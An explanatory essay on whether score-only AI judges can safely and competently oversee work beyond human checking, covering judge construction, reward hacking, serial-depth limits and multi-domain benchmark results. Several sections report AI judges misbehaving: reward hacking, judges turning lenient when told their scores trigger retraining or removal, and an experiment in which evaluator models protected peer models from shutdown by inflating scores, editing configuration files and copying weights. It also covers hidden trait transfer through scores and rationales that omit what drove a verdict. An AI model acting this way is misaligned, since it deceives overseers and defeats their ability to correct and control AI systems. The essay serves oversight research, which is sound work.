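# Can narrow AI judges oversee superhuman work?

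## What narrow and broad judges are

An AI judge is a model that evaluates the output of another model. Companies and researchers use judges to compare models, train them and decide which outputs to accept, mainly because people cannot keep up with the volume. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason, which is that human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors on tasks at or beyond expert difficulty.

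A scalar judge reads a piece of work and returns one number or a one-word verdict, with no written reasoning. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The model whose work a judge grades is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives scores for them and shifts toward whatever scored well. A scalar judge seems like a safer overseer than a general reasoning model because it does much less, but it may do too little to grade work that people cannot grade themselves.

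### One patch, two judges

*Regression errors* are bugs that a change introduces into software that used to work. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of how language models repair these bugs, describes a patch that passed every test but was wrong. The correct fix changes one line in each of two places. The language model got one place right, but at the other it deleted the block of code that runs when a certain file already exists. No test covers that case. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) calls such a patch plausible, meaning that it passes a particular test suite, and reserves "correct" for a patch that behaves as intended across the program's whole range of use.

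Suppose a scalar judge reads the bug report and the patch and returns 0.93. Most of the patch looks like a good fix, and you can't tell from the number whether the deleted block affected it. A reasoning judge might write that the patch fixes the reported problem with how the program combines two streams, but also removes the branch for an existing file. It might add that nobody asked for the removal and that users who have the file will lose a function, and then reject the patch.

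Those two verdicts are invented, but *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) reports a real pair on a school arithmetic problem. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution being judged calculated the total as $8 instead of $16. A scalar judge gave it a score of 0.999, while a reasoning judge, averaged over many written checks, gave it 0.0015. The researchers chose this example to showcase their method, so it shows only that a gap this large is possible.

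Evidence on software patches is less favorable to reasoning judges. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a reasoning judge used a rubric, a written list of criteria, and rejected 219 of 504 patches that had passed the tests reproducing the bug. Some of those patches only suppressed an error report without fixing the fault. But the judge also cited compilation errors in five patches that had evidently compiled, since they had run and passed the tests. The judge's written reasoning let the researchers see this mistake but did not prevent it.

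### How a scalar judge is built

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long vector of numbers for each one. Normally, a final layer converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual way to make a scalar judge is to attach a small output layer that computes a single score from that vector $h$, $s = w \cdot h + b$. Training then adjusts the layer's parameters, $w$ and $b$, and usually the model underneath.

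One kind of training data consists of pairs. For a task $x$, someone has marked one output as chosen ($y_c$) and the other as rejected ($y_r$). The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between their scores into a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma(s_c - s_r), \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s_c - s_r), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

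The other kind of data labels each output separately, $z = 1$ for right and $z = 0$ for wrong. Here the judge's score becomes a probability of being right, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\left[\, z \log p + (1-z)\log(1-p) \,\right], \qquad p = \sigma(s)$$

Suppose a half-trained judge scores the correct patch 1.2 and the block-deleting patch 0.7. The pair loss depends only on the difference, 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, the loss is 0.47, and training will push the scores further apart. Under cross-entropy, the correct patch has $p = 0.77$ and a loss of 0.26, while the wrong one has $p = 0.67$ and a loss of 1.10, because the judge still rates it as probably right. Subtracting 1 from both scores leaves the pair loss unchanged but lowers the summed cross-entropy from 1.37 to 1.15, because the wrong patch's probability falls below 0.5. A judge that learned only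 from pairs can therefore rank outputs, but its score of 0.7 has no meaning on its own.

A scalar judge can also do without the extra layer. Zhang and colleagues asked a model whether the answer was correct and took the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, built a judge of coding work that compares two tokens:

$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

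where each $\ell$ is the log-probability of that token. If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.75. The labels for this judge came from running tests on each attempt. A suite that misses the deleted block would thus label the bad patch "yes", and training would raise the score of patches like it.

### What a verdict is for

The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N selection, in which the policy produces N outputs and the one the judge scores highest becomes the answer. If a policy solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, then 16 attempts include at least one success 97% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore raise the success rate to 97%, while a judge that scored at random would leave it at 20%. With 32 attempts per task, Shum and colleagues' judge raised one coding model's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software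 issues. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse as N grew, because each added attempt is another chance for a bad output to get an inflated score and be selected.

A verdict can also serve as the reward in training, and this asks more of the judge. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions that were almost equally good at selection, adding 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. As a source of reward, one gave smooth improvement. The other made training unstable until it collapsed. Selection looks only at the top of the list, whereas training uses every score, including those of mediocre and failed attempts. The judge that failed was worse at telling right attempts from wrong ones across the whole range, and its calibration error was three times as large. (A calibrated judge is right about 90% of the time when it reports 0.9.)

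Training also risks reward hacking, in which the policy raises the judge's score without doing the task better. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) gives examples from security repairs, where the usual grader replays the input that caused a crash and runs some tests. A patch can pass by skipping the code that crashes, disabling the feature, or treating that one input as a special case. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so each false pass makes the policy more likely to write such patches, even if it has no intention to deceive.

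Finally, a verdict can approve or block a result. There may be only one candidate, so a ranking is useless and someone must set a threshold. This was possible with the better-calibrated judge because it gave right and wrong attempts clearly separate scores, while the other judge's scores overlapped. A wrong approval can also do serious harm. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* argues that a security fix that blocks the known trigger but breaks part of the feature is worse than no fix, because it hides the vulnerability and gives false assurance.

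All these uses assume that checking is easier than doing. The generation-verification gap measures how much easier, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) formally defines it for any pairing of a generator with a verifier. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes it from best-of-N selection, as the accuracy of the answers the judge picks minus the accuracy of the policy's first answers. If the first answers are right on 40 problems in 100 and the judge's picks are right on 55, the gap is 15 points. In the paper's tests on three small models, a policy usually gained most when a different model picked the answers.

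The gap differs between models. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with one billion parameters often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them using its own feedback. A model four times as large could teach itself logic puzzles with two or three characters, but it struggled to produce the signals it needed to learn puzzles with six to eight. Other teams have seen self-improvement in models nearly as small, so the size a model needs to improve itself seems to vary with the subject and the model family. The puzzle result is still a warning for oversight, because the aim there is to judge work harder than anything the judge has mastered.

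### Five meanings of "narrow"

Arguments about narrow judges often slide between different properties.

A scalar judge is defined by its *output*. The judge of Shum and colleagues emits one token. By contrast, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes its own principles and a critique, from which a program extracts scores between 1 and 10. A judge with a small output can pass little on to others, but it may still know a lot.

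A judge's *training objective* is what it was trained to do. The coding judge began as a general language model, but in its last stage of training it was trained only to predict "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues trained their judges jointly to check solutions and to produce correct ones, so even the version that answers with a single token was also trained to solve problems.

A judge's *subject knowledge* can be narrow whatever form its output takes. Zhang and colleagues tested judges trained only on grade-school problems on a competition problem about the equation of a line, using a solution that was wrong because of an algebra slip. The scalar judge gave it 0.827. The reasoning judge identified the slip in the written check that the paper prints, but its average score was 0.438, not far below even odds.

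*Computation* depends on the size of the model and how long it runs. Shum and colleagues' judge has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. A reasoning judge can use more computation by writing more, or by writing several independent checks and averaging them. Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 checks. Liu and colleagues point out that running a scalar judge repeatedly generally doesn't help, because it returns the same number each time.

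*Access to tools and memory* may matter as much as any of these. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined coding tasks whose tests accepted fake solutions. A language model wrote extra tests to block the fakes, and a judge assessed whether the new tests would work. In one run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only 1. Many of the new tests had simple bugs, such as a wrong import path, that running them exposes immediately. Memory raises a separate worry, because a judge that keeps unreadable notes from one case to the next can build on earlier computation that no one has inspected.

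A judge can easily be narrow in one of these ways and broad in the others. A frontier model told to answer only "yes" or "no" is narrow in output and broad in every other respect. A small model that writes pages about memory errors in C and knows nothing else is close to the reverse, with narrow knowledge and broad output. A one-token output therefore doesn't show that a judge cannot scheme, because the judge may still be broad in other respects.

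### Two claims, and what "superhuman" means for a judge

The dispute comes down to two claims, that narrow judges are safer than general reasoning models and that they are too weak for the work that most needs oversight. If both hold, developers face a tradeoff between safety and competence. Broadly, they can either accept reasoning judges and find ways to supervise them, or keep the judges narrow and rely on decomposition, which splits one hard evaluation into checks small enough for a narrow judge. But decomposition requires trusting whatever does the splitting, which means having evidence beyond its own claims that it does not work against its overseers.

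A task is superhuman for a judge when no human verdict, test result or known answer can settle, in the time available, whether the work is right. Judges learn from these sources, and developers use the same sources to measure accuracy. A formal proof that no mathematician could have found may not be superhuman by this standard, because a simple program can check it line by line. A plan for a research programme may be superhuman even if it is easy to read, since nobody can say whether it is good until the research is done. Nobody can measure a judge directly on superhuman tasks, so experiments use stand-ins, such as a deliberately weak judge on problems whose answers the researchers know, or a stronger "gold" judge whose verdicts they treat as correct.

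### What a single pass can compute

Both claims draw support from one piece of theory. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which send text through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, the computation for every token happens at the same time; only the layers follow one another. A longer input makes the computation wider and hardly any deeper. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this for Google's Gemma 3 models. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the longest chain of dependent elementary operations between reading $T$ tokens and producing the next one is at most

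$$11{,}322 + 20 \log_2 T$$

Doubling the input adds only 20 operations to the bound.

Complexity theorists describe such computation with circuits. The class TC⁰ contains highly parallel problems, those that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results showing that a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it writes no intermediate text and its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. A scalar judge is such a transformer. If current conjectures hold, it cannot in general follow an arbitrary finite-state machine through a long input, or decide whether a path connects two points in a large directed network. Tracing what a program does after a thousand steps is a similar task.

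Intermediate text lifts the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to a new pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth adds little, so a judge that appends a brief remark to its verdict is still almost as limited. Linear growth lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, and quadratic growth lets it decide whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another. Polynomial growth lets it solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

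On some problems, a crowd of quick judges can't make up the difference by voting. *Let Me Think!* (2025) considers a network problem that one sufficiently long chain of reasoning solves. It proves, again under a standard conjecture, that a majority vote over polynomially many short chains does barely better than a coin toss. Smaller checks can replace a long chain of reasoning only if someone has divided the problem so that each check covers a different part of it.

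The theory has limits. No one has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time; Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. The theorems also concern how difficulty grows with input length, so they do not rule out any particular 200-line patch. And they describe what some setting of the weights could compute, which may be far more than a trained model computes. The same cautions apply when the theory is used for reassurance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that shallow circuits probably cannot solve planning problems, which suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning within one pass. But the bound of more than 11,000 sequential operations is not small, and because it is an upper limit, it does not show how much planning a model can do within it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a persistent memory that people cannot read removes the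 bound.

### Why it matters how much working the policy shows

A scalar judge that cannot carry out long serial reasoning may still be able to grade some. Feng and colleagues model a deduction as a path through a network, where each point is an intermediate conclusion and each link is a valid inference. The task is to find a path from the premises to the result, which is hard to do in parallel because each step depends on where the previous one led. The simplest version of this problem is complete for the class NL. When some conclusions need several premises at once, the problem is as hard as any solvable in polynomial time.

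To check a complete path $v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_k$, a judge must confirm that $v_0$ is the premise, that $v_k$ is the result and that every pair $(v_i, v_{i+1})$ is a valid link. Because no link depends on the verdict about any other, the judge can check them all at once and combine the answers with a single AND. This procedure stays within TC⁰ however long the path is. The policy needed many written steps to find the derivation, but a judge given those steps can in principle check them in a single pass.

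If the policy skips part of the path, for example by writing $v_3$ and then $v_7$, the judge has to find out for itself whether a chain of valid inferences joins them, which is a smaller version of the search problem. If the policy shows only its final answer, the judge must in effect solve the task. The patch with the deleted block is closer to this second case, because it changes the code without any argument that the change is safe. A full argument would need a line such as "the file never exists when this code runs", and a judge could check that line in isolation and find it false.

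The model understates how hard checking is because it treats each inference as a lookup. In the proof, the table of valid links is either part of the input or stored in the judge's weights, so the judge already has the subject knowledge it needs. In a real proof or research argument, a single step, even one introduced with "clearly", can take a long search to check. Reliability is also a problem, because one wrong check can change the result of the final AND. A judge that is right about each step 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets every step of a 200-step derivation right only about 13% of the time.

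## What a score-only output does and does not make safe

The safety case for scalar judges is older than the practice of having language models grade one another. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) discusses oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and the danger that an oracle's answer might help it escape confinement. The most extreme design lets the oracle answer only "yes" or "no", which is safe because neither word is likely to lead anyone to release it. A looser design estimates the length of the shortest harmful message and permits only shorter answers.

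The argument that score-only output makes a judge safer has four parts. First, the judge can output only a number, so it cannot run code, copy files or change its own settings. Second, it writes no text, so it cannot send instructions to another model or leave notes for a later copy of itself. Third, it cannot persuade anyone, because a score such as 0.93 contains no argument, whereas a reasoning judge could write a convincing defense of a bad patch. Fourth, it answers in a single pass, so it has little serial computation in which to form a plan. Even a judge with bad goals would therefore have few ways to pursue them. If this is right, overseers don't need to know a judge's goals, which they have no reliable way of finding out.

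Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models acting as evaluators protected other models from shutdown by inflating their scores, editing configuration files and copying model weights to other servers. A judge that outputs only a score can't edit files or copy weights, but it could still inflate a score.

A verdict can still do harm by itself. The oracle argument depends on both permitted answers being harmless, and this fails when a "yes" approves something, such as a patch with a hidden vulnerability. If the overseers have already agreed to act on the judge's verdicts, the judge doesn't need to persuade them. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) raises a similar worry about oracles that only do mathematics, since a larger AI system might exploit their flaws to manipulate the user. The oracle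 argument also covers only one answer at a time, while a judge used in training may give millions.

### How a million one-bit verdicts add up

Suppose a judge compares two outputs for each of a million training examples and returns one bit each time. The verdicts can carry at most a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, enough for roughly 20,000 words of plain text. (A score with two decimal places could carry up to 6.7 bits instead of one.) A judge that used all this capacity for its own purposes would appear to grade at random, and its overseers would soon replace it, but it would need far less capacity to steer a policy.

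Suppose the judge is right whenever one output is clearly better. In 100,000 of the million pairs, the outputs are equally good and one flatters the user. An unbiased judge would pick the flattering output half the time, but this one picks it 52% of the time. An auditor who reads 100 of these pairs would find about 52 flattering choices on average instead of 50, but chance alone moves the count by about 5 either way. To have a reasonable chance of noticing the bias, the auditor would need around 2,500 such pairs and would have to know to count flattering choices.

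Training uses all 100,000. If developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to the verdicts, flattery earns an extra $\ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08$. The usual training objective rewards high scores $r$ but subtracts a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the starting policy. Its exact solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. A policy that flattered in half of such cases would end up doing so in 69% of them. With $\lambda = 1$ it would reach only 52%, so the outcome depends heavily on how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. Real training also stops short of the exact solution. Still, a bias too small for a spot check to catch can become obvious in the policy, even if the judge doesn't intend it, because errors in one direction accumulate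 over 100,000 verdicts while random errors mostly cancel.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates that reinforcement learning conveys roughly one bit of information per episode, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) reports that the attempt behind a single reward can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. This is a reason to doubt that a judge could teach a policy a detailed plan through scores alone. Scores could more easily strengthen an existing disposition, because a policy that already flatters some of the time needs very little information to do it more often.

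### Traits that pass through scores

In the flattery example, an auditor could at least see the trait in the outputs. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge's verdicts can pass on a trait unrelated to the work. The researchers used two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one as the student and one as the judge. For each prompt, the student wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. They then told the judge that it loved, for example, cats, and measured how much more probable each continuation became under that instruction than under a neutral one. They labeled the continuation with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected.

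After training on up to 30,000 such pairs, the student picked cats more often in multiple-choice questions than a control model did. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels, it picked cats less often. The effect was similar for lions and weaker for pandas. The paper describes this as one bit per example, but the judge also decided which two of the five lists to use. There are 20 ways to choose a best and a worst, so each prompt could carry up to 4.3 bits. Subtracting the neutral scores also isolated the trait, which ordinary grading would not do.

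Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed that second advantage. They used group relative policy optimization, a common method in which a policy attempts a prompt several times and moves toward the attempts that score above the group's average. The students were small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, that wrote only numbers or invented syllables. A judge that preferred one animal scored their outputs, and the researchers compared each run with a second run whose judge preferred another animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved detectably toward its judge's animal. Replacing the scores with rankings made no detectable difference in the two settings they tested, so the order alone can transmit the trait. When they removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, the effect disappeared.

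These effects are small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and students' actual answers shifted in only two of the animal settings. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. Using a judge from a different family than the policy therefore looks like an easy precaution against this hidden transfer, although it would do nothing about a judge that openly favors flattery. The precaution may be worth taking because, when the researchers repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some students' answers did become ruder or harsher.

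### "Freedom" and "Love"

Researchers planted the traits in those experiments. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that nobody had planted. They asked how much of a language model's values remains after developers turn it into a scalar judge.

In an earlier study by the same group, ten leading open judges scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A judge made from Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". The same developer used the same preference data to make a judge from Meta's Llama, which favored variants of "Freedom". The base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how differently the ten judges ranked tokens.

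The 2026 paper tested this more thoroughly, with ten judges (four Gemma-based and six Llama-based) and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Instead of the whole vocabulary, the judges scored words from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values. Some of these words concern *agency*, or individual goals ("success", "skills"), and others concern *communion*, or relationships ("love", "friends"). Llama judges ranked agency words higher than Gemma judges did, and Gemma judges ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the judges were not simply scoring familiar words highly regardless of the question.

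The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call medium. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher group would score higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma judges had on average five communion words and no agency words. Llama judges also had more words about love than about freedom, with averages of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

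Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the underlying language models. They compared the probabilities that a Llama and a Gemma model gave to the 85,517 tokens they share, weighting each difference by how likely the token was. "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama, while "Love" ranked second for Gemma, after a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap tended to grow with size. The difference in agency and communion already existed in the pretrained versions, before any training on instructions or preferences.

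Existing judges differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. This time they scored the full vocabulary, at intervals during training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. Judges based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others after that much training. A large gap also remained between an outside developer's judges after more than 630,000 pairs, but that developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

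A scalar judge can thus keep dispositions of the model it came from, even though it outputs only a number. Ordinary preference training removes them slowly. Nothing in the experiments suggests that these judges are scheming, have goals, know that they are influencing anyone, or would act differently if unobserved. The researchers also trained no policy on the biased scores, and a preference for the word "freedom" may have no bearing on whether a judge can find a bug. An inherited bias matters for oversight because it pushes every verdict in the same direction, so the error accumulates over a million examples.

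Reasoning judges differ by model too. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs on classifying answers as accurate or not. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but on answers that nearly matched the correct one, three of the models were never lenient and a fourth always was. Raising the reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency.

### When a judge knows what its verdict will do

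A judge that can read instructions can also read about the consequences of its verdict. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,520 responses, ranging from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and had three judges label each one safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One set was neutral, and the other three were otherwise identical but added a short notice that low scores would lead to the evaluated model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

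The largest shift that the paper highlights came from a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1. On 150 subtly harmful responses, it called 33.1% unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release. The drop of 9.8 points was about 15 responses, and the researchers had expected this notice to make judges stricter. Elsewhere the effect was much smaller. The paper reports average shifts toward leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points across two safety benchmarks, but its detailed results average 0.3 to 2.6 points. On one of those benchmarks, some judges became slightly stricter.

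Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning judge's written thoughts revealed the influence. They searched for words such as "retrain", "shut down", "consequence" and "production", and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning cannot reveal this bias. However, thousands of discussions of harmful content should contain "consequence" or "production" occasionally by chance, so the search may not have worked. A keyword search can also miss a paraphrase.

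The other two judges don't reason before answering, and they also became more lenient. Written reasoning is therefore not the cause, and a scalar judge that read the same notice might shift just as much. Limiting its input to the work, with nothing about what will follow from the verdict, would protect it. A more ambitious idea, covered later, is to train a predictor to have no stake in the outcome.

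*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that written reasons can leave out what influenced a verdict. Six judges chose between pairs of responses with made-up labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025. On creative writing, swapping the dates changed how often Claude 3 Haiku picked the first response by 71 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. Two other judges mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but swapping them still shifted those judges' choices by 32 and 37 points. All six models are now old, and the reply format put the choice before the reason, so the explanation had little chance to shape the decision.

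### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reach the correct verdict without identifying any of the reasons it is correct. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often this happens. The researchers started with cases in which human experts had compared two responses and written down their reasons. GPT-5 split these explanations into separate points, such as "response A exceeds the length limit", and the researchers kept cases with three to seven points. Each judge then listed its own reasons, in order of importance, before giving a verdict.

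Another model matched the two lists. Each of the judge's reasons could count toward only one human reason, so a vague remark could not earn credit several times over. If $S_k$ is the total match score in case $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of human reasons, then *rationale consistency* over $N$ cases is

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

In one case the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred response B, partly because response A was too long and didn't name the product. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, gave reasons that matched three of the experts' four points, including both of these problems. o3-mini's reasons matched none of the four. It credited B for its emoji and for a heading that promised ads under 100 characters, apparently without checking their length.

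Over the whole benchmark, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models tested reached only about 0.4. Training one model on verdicts alone lowered its rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 and raised the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge for good reasons as well as the right verdict, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. Average accuracy on two other benchmarks also improved, from 80.3% to 84.6% for their larger judge, which suggests that the better reasons helped it reach correct verdicts.

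The paper calls correct verdicts with poor reasons "deceptive alignment". Elsewhere in AI safety, that term means a model pretends to share its overseers' goals, and the study has no evidence of pretense. The study measures how well a judge's stated reasons agree with those of human experts, not whether those reasons caused the verdict. A judge might recite the experts' points but decide on some other basis, or find a valid flaw that the experts missed and get no credit for it. The second problem would be serious on superhuman tasks, because there may be no reliable list of human reasons to match.

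### What an auditor gains from a rationale

How much a rationale helps depends on what the auditor wants to know, but it can be good evidence about the work. If a judge writes that an advertisement is 112 characters long, anyone can count the characters, and the count is useful whether or not the judge's statement influenced the verdict. In the patch study, a reasoning judge cited false compilation errors, but even these were specific enough for people to catch. A remark that response B "is more detailed" gives an auditor much less to check, and verdict-only training pushed the Qwen team's judge toward remarks of that kind.

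A judge's rationale is weak evidence about the judge itself. Researchers found the effects of dates, retraining notices and base models by holding the work or the question fixed, changing one thing and comparing the judges' outputs. Reading the explanations would have revealed few of these effects. An auditor can run the same tests on a judge that outputs only a score, often more easily, because it takes little compute to run and returns the same score for the same input. A rationale may also do harm by making a bad verdict look well supported, and this danger grows when a policy learns to mislead its judge.

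Some of this depends on whether the judge writes its notes before its scores. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare summaries under true, false and meaningless labels, and found that both the rankings and the explanations shifted toward the labels. In their remedy, the judge first takes notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source text, then scores from those notes alone and cannot edit them. This made both verdicts and explanations considerably more stable when the labels changed. It also gives an auditor a fixed set of quotations to check, although the judge still chooses which passages to quote.

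Testing a judge by changing one thing at a time is limited to the changes someone thinks to try. Christian and colleagues largely avoided this limit by scoring every possible one-word answer. No one can score every possible patch or research plan, so for the work that most needs oversight, the auditor has to guess what biases a judge might have.

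## Judging answers to reasoning problems in fourteen subjects

When a problem has a known answer, researchers can count a judge's mistakes instead of guessing at its biases. Most of the early evidence of this kind came from mathematics, and it favored judges that check every step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such judges also do better in other subjects. It compares four judges, trained under one protocol, on mathematics, fourteen academic subjects, and separate tests of science, medicine and law.

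### Four judges and how they score

An outcome judge learns from one label per solution, which records whether the final answer is right. A process judge learns from a label for each step. Lee and colleagues built a scalar and a reasoning version of each. They split solutions into steps at blank lines, so a solution to a question $q$ is a sequence of steps $r_1, \ldots, r_T$.

The scalar outcome judge reads the whole solution, working included, and returns one score between 0 and 1. The scalar process judge returns a score after every step, and the lowest of these becomes the score of the solution:

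$$s_{\text{outcome}} = f(q, r_1, \ldots, r_T), \qquad s_{\text{process}} = \min_{1 \le t \le T} g(q, r_1, \ldots, r_t)$$

If four steps score 0.96, 0.91, 0.35 and 0.88, the solution gets 0.35, the lowest of the four. Using the average, the product or the last score instead made little difference. The process judge was trained on each solution only up to its first wrong step, on the assumption that everything after a mistake is wrong too.

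The reasoning judges write $M$ separate checks of the same solution. Each check ends in "Yes" or "No", and comparing the probabilities of those two tokens, as Shum and colleagues' coding judge does, gives it a score $p_m$. The solution's score is the average:

$$s_{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

Three checks that end at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 give a score of 0.65. The reasoning outcome judge can discuss the solution in any order. The reasoning process judge has to rule on each step in turn. If it calls a step incorrect, it stops there and rejects the solution.

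Much of the reasoning judges' skill came from a larger model. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, wrote four checks of every training solution, and the researchers kept only the checks whose verdicts agreed with the labels. For the process version, the verdict on every step up to the first error had to agree. Nobody trained a policy to score well with any of the four judges, so the results only cover using the judges to select answers.

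For mathematics, judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learned from PRM800K, a collection of solutions whose steps people had labeled. For the wider comparison, judges with 14 billion parameters learned from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in subjects that range from law and history to engineering. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated about 84,000 training solutions to 5,750 questions, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with access to the correct answers labeled the steps.

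### The reasoning outcome judge leads

Five policies then answered 2,063 new MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each judge picked the best of 16 attempts. "Majority vote" means taking the most common answer without a judge. The last column shows how often at least one attempt was right, which is the highest score any judge could achieve.

| Policy (parameters) | First answer | Majority vote | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Reasoning outcome | Reasoning process | Any of 16 right |
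|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

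The reasoning outcome judge performed best with every policy. On average, a perfect judge would have improved on the first answer by 30 points. The reasoning outcome judge improved on it by 16 points and the scalar outcome judge by 12, so the scalar judge achieved most of the reasoning judge's gain without written reasoning.

Lee and colleagues are a little harsh in calling the reasoning process judge uncompetitive. With 4 attempts per question it trailed the scalar outcome judge by 1.6 points on average, but with 16 attempts it had caught up. That is still poor for a judge that writes ten checks of every solution, because it did no better than judges that write nothing.

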